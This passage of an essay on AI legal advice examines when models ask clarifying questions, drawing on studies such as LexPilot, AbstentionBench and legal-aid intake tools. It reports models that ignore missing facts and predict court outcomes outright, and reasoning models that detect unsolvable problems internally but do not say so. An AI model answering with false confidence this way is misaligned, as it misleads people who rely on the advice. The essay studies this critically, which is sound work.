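Human advisers ask clarifying questions. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) describes a woman who told a new lawyer that a voodoo doll was harming her. The lawyer kept asking questions, learned that a housemate was threatening the woman with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

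To fill a gap in a user's prompt by asking a clarifying question, a model has to notice that a fact is missing, choose a question that obtains it, and use the reply. If it managed each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes the user's time, so a model should not ask about everything it does not know. Let p be the probability that the missing fact changes the advice, L the loss if the person acts on the wrong advice, and c the cost of asking. A question is worth asking when:

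pL > c

In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 tenants who send Tenant B's message have given written notice, so telling all of them that they have no defence is wrong 40% of the time, and p = 0.4. Suppose the wrong advice costs such a tenant $5,000 on average, so L = $5,000, and a minute spent answering a question costs $1. Then pL is $2,000, far more than the $1 cost of the question.

The cost of asking also includes the risk that people give up. If a question makes 2% of users leave, and leaving without advice costs them $2,000 on average, c rises to $1 + 0.02 × $2,000 = $41. Asking about the letter is still clearly worthwhile, but a question with only a 0.5% chance of changing the advice is not, because its expected benefit is 0.005 × $5,000 = $25.

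A conditional answer, such as "you have a defence if you gave written notice first", makes asking less valuable, because some tenants will realize that the condition applies to them. If 30% of those with a letter don't realize this, asking is worth 0.4 × 0.3 × 5,000 = $600, still well above $41. A model can also give the conditional answer and ask the question in the same reply, which protects people who never write back.

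These calculations assume that the user answers the question correctly and the model uses the answer. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the benefit halves.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

Models seldom ask clarifying questions unless someone instructs them to. In the chat logs described earlier, Baek and colleagues found that models seldom gave direct answers to long but uninformative requests for advice, yet asked hardly more questions than they did for typical requests. The models did ask questions when requests were short and vague.

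Neither length nor topic explains why uninformative messages get direct answers less often. Among messages of similar length, the rate of direct answers was still 29 to 48 percentage points lower for uninformative ones, and it was lower in all seven topic groups. The logs come largely from older models, and the pattern is only an association.

Long, uninformative messages are easy to detect. Given one of these and one other message, a simple specificity score identifies the uninformative one 91% of the time. Developers could use such a score to decide when a model should consider asking a clarifying question.

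*LexPilot*, the Chinese study that compared how lay students and law students write up a case, found a similar problem in newer models. Zhang and colleagues showed each of 16 students 50 real civil cases for two minutes each. The students then wrote from memory to an imaginary legal assistant, as if they were the person suing. Each case depended on two key details. Students without legal training wrote messages nearly as long as the law students' but left out at least one of these details 44% of the time, compared with 21% for law students.

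The researchers gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Only 4% to 7% of the replies mentioned that information was missing. Another 27% to 35% gave general advice that covered the different possibilities, like the conditional answer to Tenant B. The remaining replies, about 60% to 70%, ignored the gap, and more than half of those predicted the court's decision outright.

In one case, a man had taken a neighbour's sheep because her flock had eaten his crops. After the police mediated, the two signed a document. The neighbour then took 500 bundles of his cornstalks. His claim depended on whether the document had given her the cornstalks, but he did not say whether it had. Kimi K2.5 told him he could "absolutely sue".

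Training may encourage such answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no proper answer because they left out information, assumed something false or concerned something unknown. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer, even in maths and science, which this training covers. One plausible reason is that the training rewards a correct final answer, and practice problems nearly always have one.

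The models may still detect the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study, reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to say when a problem is unsolvable. If that also holds for legal advice, instructions could help, because part of the difficulty would be how the model responds to a problem it has detected. However, both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and declining to answer is not the same as asking a useful question.

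In the main LexPilot experiment, researchers told ten models to predict a court's decision if the facts were sufficient, and otherwise to ask one question at a time. The experiment used 432 Chinese court judgments covering 36 kinds of civil dispute. For each judgment, a language model wrote two versions of a conversation between a client and an adviser, one with all the facts and one without some details that the court's decision depended on. Legal experts checked and corrected both versions.

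Claude Opus 5 did best overall. It treated 84% of the incomplete conversations as incomplete, but also 39% of the complete ones. Eight of the other nine models also did better on the incomplete conversations than on the complete ones. The 84% is not directly comparable to the earlier 4% to 7%, because these conversations differ from the students' messages, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a plain instruction to ask when necessary has a big effect.

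### Choosing a question that obtains the fact

A useful question is one whose possible answers lead to different advice. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, describe a problem as a set of variables linked by rules, in which one variable lacks a value. The right question asks for the value that settles the result. In the tenants' state, the defence depends on three conditions:

Defence = no heating AND written notice AND notice before withholding rent

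Tenant B's message establishes only the first of the three facts. The model can ask about the other two with one question, "Did you write to your landlord about the heating before you stopped paying rent?" It doesn't need to ask "What is your landlord's name?" because the answer cannot change the result. Li and colleagues tested problems with only one necessary value missing, but people describing a real situation often leave out several.

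LexPilot tested this step separately by telling the models that something was missing and giving them two attempts to ask about it. An attempt succeeded if the question concerned the point in dispute and the client had the information to answer it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 74% of cases and GPT-5.6-Sol in 73%.

A model that is good at noticing missing information is not always good at asking about it. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in Chinese law, recognised incomplete cases better than all five of the freely downloadable general models, but it succeeded in asking about the gap only 62% of the time, less often than most of them. The three leading commercial models had the most trouble with disputes about amounts of money, perhaps because the relevant figures were scattered across the account.

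A model can also ask about a fact without asking about the evidence for it. *PLawBench* (2026) analysed 183 poor replies from a test in which models advised members of the public, and found that the models often failed to ask for evidence of key facts. For example, a model might establish that Tenant B wrote to the landlord but not ask whether Tenant B kept a copy.

Real lawyers noticed similar omissions. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) had four lawyers each review ten chatbot conversations. A personal injury lawyer noted that some chatbots did not ask people in car accidents about neurological injuries. In this lawyer's experience, clients tend to talk about broken bones and whatever else seems most serious to them.

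The missing information may also be the person's goal. When users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, chatbots suggested strategies such as filing for bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer said that an adviser would first need to know the owner's finances and whether delaying the sale would help. Similarly, asking Tenant B "Do you want to stay in the apartment?" would show whether the tenant needs a defence or has already found a new home and needs only a date.

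Most of these findings come from Chinese cases or small samples. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests the same skills on American law. It has 58 legal questions and 144 versions with something important removed, and it checks whether a model identifies what is missing and avoids a premature conclusion.

### Using the reply

LexPilot also measured whether asking led to better predictions of what the court decided. A court could support a claim, partly support it or dismiss it. The researchers scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa:

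κ = 1 − (observed error ÷ error expected by chance)

A score of 1 means every prediction was right, and 0 means the predictions were no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as much as being off by one category.

Each model predicted the decisions from the incomplete conversations, first without asking questions and then after asking up to three questions of another language model playing the client. It also made predictions from the complete conversations. For three of the models, the researchers added two artificial conditions. In one, the questions always obtained the missing facts, and in the other they never did.

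| Condition | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that missed the facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| No questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| The model's own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Questions that obtained the facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Complete conversation | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

Asking clarifying questions helped eight of the ten models, and the average gain across all ten was 0.041. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.087, about 40% of the difference between the incomplete and complete conversations.

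Badly aimed questions made predictions worse than no questions. The irrelevant answers may have distracted the models, but the experiment did not test why. The researchers constructed these exchanges, so the low scores do not show how often models ask such questions on their own.

Obtaining the missing facts was not enough to match the complete conversations. After asking its own questions, Claude Opus 5 was still 0.128 short. Questions that always obtained the facts would have recovered 0.039 of that, leaving 0.089. The pattern was the same for the other two models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that how the dialogue presented the information may have contributed. Having the model restate all the facts in order before it gives advice might help, but this would need testing.

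The results come from invented conversations about Chinese civil cases, and predicting a judgment is different from advising someone what to do. Still, they are the best available evidence that a model can improve its legal conclusions by asking questions.

### AI in legal aid intake

Legal aid offices ask intake questions to find out what someone's problem is and whether the office can help. People may wait on the phone for hours to answer them, so researchers have tried having a model ask the questions first.

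In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) built and tested an early example, a housing tool for four legal aid programmes in Missouri. Tenants described their problem in their own words on a website. GPT-4-turbo then compared the description with the local programme's rules and either told the tenant whether they probably qualified or asked a follow-up question, with a limit of ten questions.

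One programme's rules closely match Tenant B's situation. For disputes about the condition of a home, including a lack of heat, the tenant must have told the landlord about the problem, and the landlord must have failed to fix it. A model with that rule in its prompt has a direct reason to ask whether the tenant told the landlord. A general chatbot has to recall the rule and apply the right state's version before it can detect that the tenant's message leaves this out.

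Steenhuis and Westermann tested eight models' first replies to 16 invented problems under three programmes' rules. In the 384 results, the models asked an unnecessary question 83 times, wrongly accepted someone 49 times and wrongly turned someone away only three times. The researchers had designed the prompt mainly to avoid wrongful rejections. This fits the rule for when to ask, since a needless question usually does much less harm than losing the chance of a lawyer.

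Longer conversations had the opposite problem. The researchers played tenants who gave only a little information at a time, and a legal aid lawyer reviewed 11 of the transcripts. The lawyer judged the result correct in eight but thought the model had missed useful questions in seven. This may be partly because the lawyer needed enough detail to decide whether to take a case, while the tool only checked whether someone met the minimum requirements.

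Steenhuis and Harvey's newer tool, FETCH, helps the Oregon State Bar direct people to the right kind of lawyer. Several models suggest follow-up questions, and another combines them. To test it, the researchers created 200 short problems, each leaving out a fact that should change the type of lawyer needed. In one, a person with an injured knee does not say that the accident happened at work.

In 138 of the 200 cases (69%), FETCH asked a question that would reveal the hidden fact. The table shows the results overall and for four of the ten problem types.

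| What the hidden fact decides | Question brought out the fact | Expected category afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person is a tenant or a landlord | 19 of 20 | 18 of 19 |
| Whether a family case involves domestic violence | 2 of 20 | 2 of 2 |
| Whether an injury falls under workers' compensation | 19 of 20 | 5 of 19 |
| Whether a job dispute involves a state agency hearing | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
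| All ten types | 138 of 200 | 90 of 138 |

FETCH rarely asked about domestic violence, and although it nearly always asked about injuries, it often failed to make use of the answers. Overall, follow-up questions corrected 18 wrong classifications and made four correct ones wrong. The simulated applicants always gave the hidden fact when a question called for it, and real people would probably do so less often.

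The domestic violence result strongly supports combining a model's own questions with some fixed ones. Steenhuis and Harvey cite experts who recommend screening for violence in every family case, because people may not volunteer this information. A general instruction to ask about whatever seems unclear won't ensure this screening, since an account of a divorce can seem clear even if it leaves out violence. An eviction tool could likewise always ask about repairs and written notice.

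### Whether questions would narrow the gap

Clarifying questions should help most where people leave out the most. Let m_A and m_B be the shares of groups A and B whose messages lack a decisive fact, and r_A and r_B the shares of those missing facts that questions recover. The difference between the groups shrinks if questions recover more facts for group B:

m_B r_B > m_A r_A

Suppose 20% of messages from group A and 45% from group B leave out a decisive fact, roughly as in the LexPilot writing experiment. If clarifying questions recover 90% of these facts from group A and 60% from group B, the shares still missing fall to 2% and 18%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 16. If they recover only 30% from group B, 31.5% of its messages still lack the fact and the gap grows to 29.5 points, although group B would be better off in both cases than without the questions.

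The result therefore depends on how well less articulate people answer questions. They may do much better at this than at writing a first message, because a direct question tells them what matters. In the British medical experiment, for example, people left out symptoms they could have reported if asked.

Some people also answer vaguely or get things wrong at first. LexPilot simulated both. When clients replied vaguely at first and gave the full answer only if the model asked again, Claude Opus 5's gain from asking fell from 0.087 to 0.047. When clients first gave an incomplete or mistaken answer and then corrected it themselves, the gain fell to 0.019. The other two models also lost much of the benefit, though all three still did better when they asked questions than when they didn't.

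The separate DLawBench study, in which models did worse with reluctant clients, suggests the same. Zhang and colleagues (a different team) warn that testing models only with cooperative clients would overestimate their abilities.

If models behave as they did in Baek and colleagues' logs, someone who writes two rambling pages about a landlord will also get fewer questions than someone who sends one vague line. Researchers have not yet tested whether clarifying questions narrow the gap between real people with different levels of education. The audit described earlier could test this by comparing the quality of the first reply each group receives with the quality of the advice it gets by the end of the conversation.

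### What questions cost the user

Asking too often would annoy articulate users most. Applying Claude Opus 5's error rates to the students' messages gives a rough estimate of how often it would ask. Of 100 messages from lay students, 44 lacked a key detail. The model would ask for clarification on 37 of those, and needlessly on 22 of the 56 complete messages. For law students, it would ask on 17 of the 21 incomplete messages, and needlessly on 31 of the 79 complete ones.

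Asking many questions can drive users away, even if each question is useful. If 2% of the remaining users left at each question, about 18% would be gone after ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Stanford Law School warns that confusing questions during intake can discourage people from pursuing their rights. The people most likely to be confused by a question may well be those who had trouble describing their problem in the first place.

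Seven employees of the Oregon State Bar tried an early version of FETCH and complained about legal jargon, unexplained abbreviations, duplicate questions and requests for information the person had already given. Steenhuis and Harvey rewrote the instructions twice to fix this. The share of question sets that a model graded as acceptable rose from 83% to 90%. But an experienced lawyer slightly preferred the first rewrite to the second, by 79 to 64, and usually disliked both. A developer who relied only on the automatic grades would have thought the second rewrite had solved the problem. Staff were happier after the researchers replaced one of the cheap models with GPT-5, at a projected extra cost of $300 a year.

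Some people cannot answer even a well-chosen question. Tenant B may not know whether a text message counts as written notice. "Have you sent your landlord any letters, emails or texts about the heating?" is easier to answer, because it is about what happened and the model can work out whether that counts as notice. Users also need a way to say that they don't know, and the model must not treat that as a no.

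Sensitive questions carry other risks. Steenhuis and Harvey warn that asking about violence can distress people who have experienced it, although they cite interview research that found only slight harm. They also describe a study of a family court tool whose users were unsure how the court would use their answers. Explaining why a question matters could help with both problems.

Answering a clarifying question can put a user's privacy at risk, even when the answer is easy to give. In Escher and colleagues' review, an immigration lawyer objected to a chatbot that asked about an expired visa, arrests and previous removal from the country. A client can tell a lawyer such things in confidence, and the law protects their conversation from outsiders, but a chatbot offers neither protection. The lawyer raised this about only one conversation, but a text search showed that six other models had also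 asked whether the user or a relative had been deported.

For an undocumented immigrant, the risk from disclosing information may outweigh the benefit of more precise advice. A model could explain what follows from each answer and suggest discussing the details with a lawyer. The Missouri tool took a simpler precaution by asking tenants to describe their problem without identifying themselves.

### How questions lead towards legal advice

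In most American states, anyone may provide general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Doing so without a licence is the unauthorised practice of law. The limits vary by state, and courts can punish violations with fines or jail.

Asking a clarifying question can move a model from giving general information to giving legal advice. Explaining that tenants have a defence if they gave written notice before withholding rent is general information, but asking Tenant B about the letter and then replying "you have a defence, and here is what to file" applies the rule to one person's facts. A model that makes better use of the reply therefore gives an answer closer to legal advice.

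Escher and colleagues tested how often chatbots give legal advice. They took 65 court decisions about people accused of practising law without a licence, turned the clients' situations into requests for help, and sent them to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Another model compared each reply with what the court in that case had considered legal practice. By this standard, 58.4% of the 26,910 replies contained legal advice, and newer models gave it more often. When users named their state, the kind of detail a model would ask for in a clarifying question, the rate rose for 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 percentage points.

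Company policy may explain part of the increase over time. In 2023, Anthropic told its models to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice. In its 2026 guidelines, Anthropic says Claude can be like a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

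A model classified the replies behind the 58.4% figure and agreed only moderately well with human experts, so the figure is not a count of proven violations. The researchers also wrote the requests to elicit work that courts reserve for lawyers. Whether a chatbot can practise law at all is unsettled. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer argues that ChatGPT did so by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court papers. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

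Escher and colleagues want authorities to enforce the existing rules, because the lawyers who reviewed the conversations found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. Their review did not compare people who used a chatbot with people who had no help, so it does not show which group would be worse off. It also leaves developers in a difficult position, because the lawyers criticised chatbots for not asking for essential facts, but a chatbot that asked for them and used the answers would be doing more of what the rules reserve for lawyers.

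A cautious developer could respond by having the model ask no questions and give only general information. That would suit Tenant A much better than Tenant B, because Tenant A can apply a conditional answer to a well-organised set of facts. The Missouri and Oregon tools avoid much of the problem by using people's replies to direct them to a lawyer, which works only if a lawyer is available.

Some scholars and practitioners have proposed exempting chatbots that pass a certification process. Texas took a broader approach in 1999, changing its statute to exclude software that carries a disclaimer after a federal court ruled that a program for writing wills and other documents amounted to practising law. A similar exemption for chatbots would let a model ask Tenant B about the letter and explain what the answer means, but a disclaimer would not make the explanation correct.
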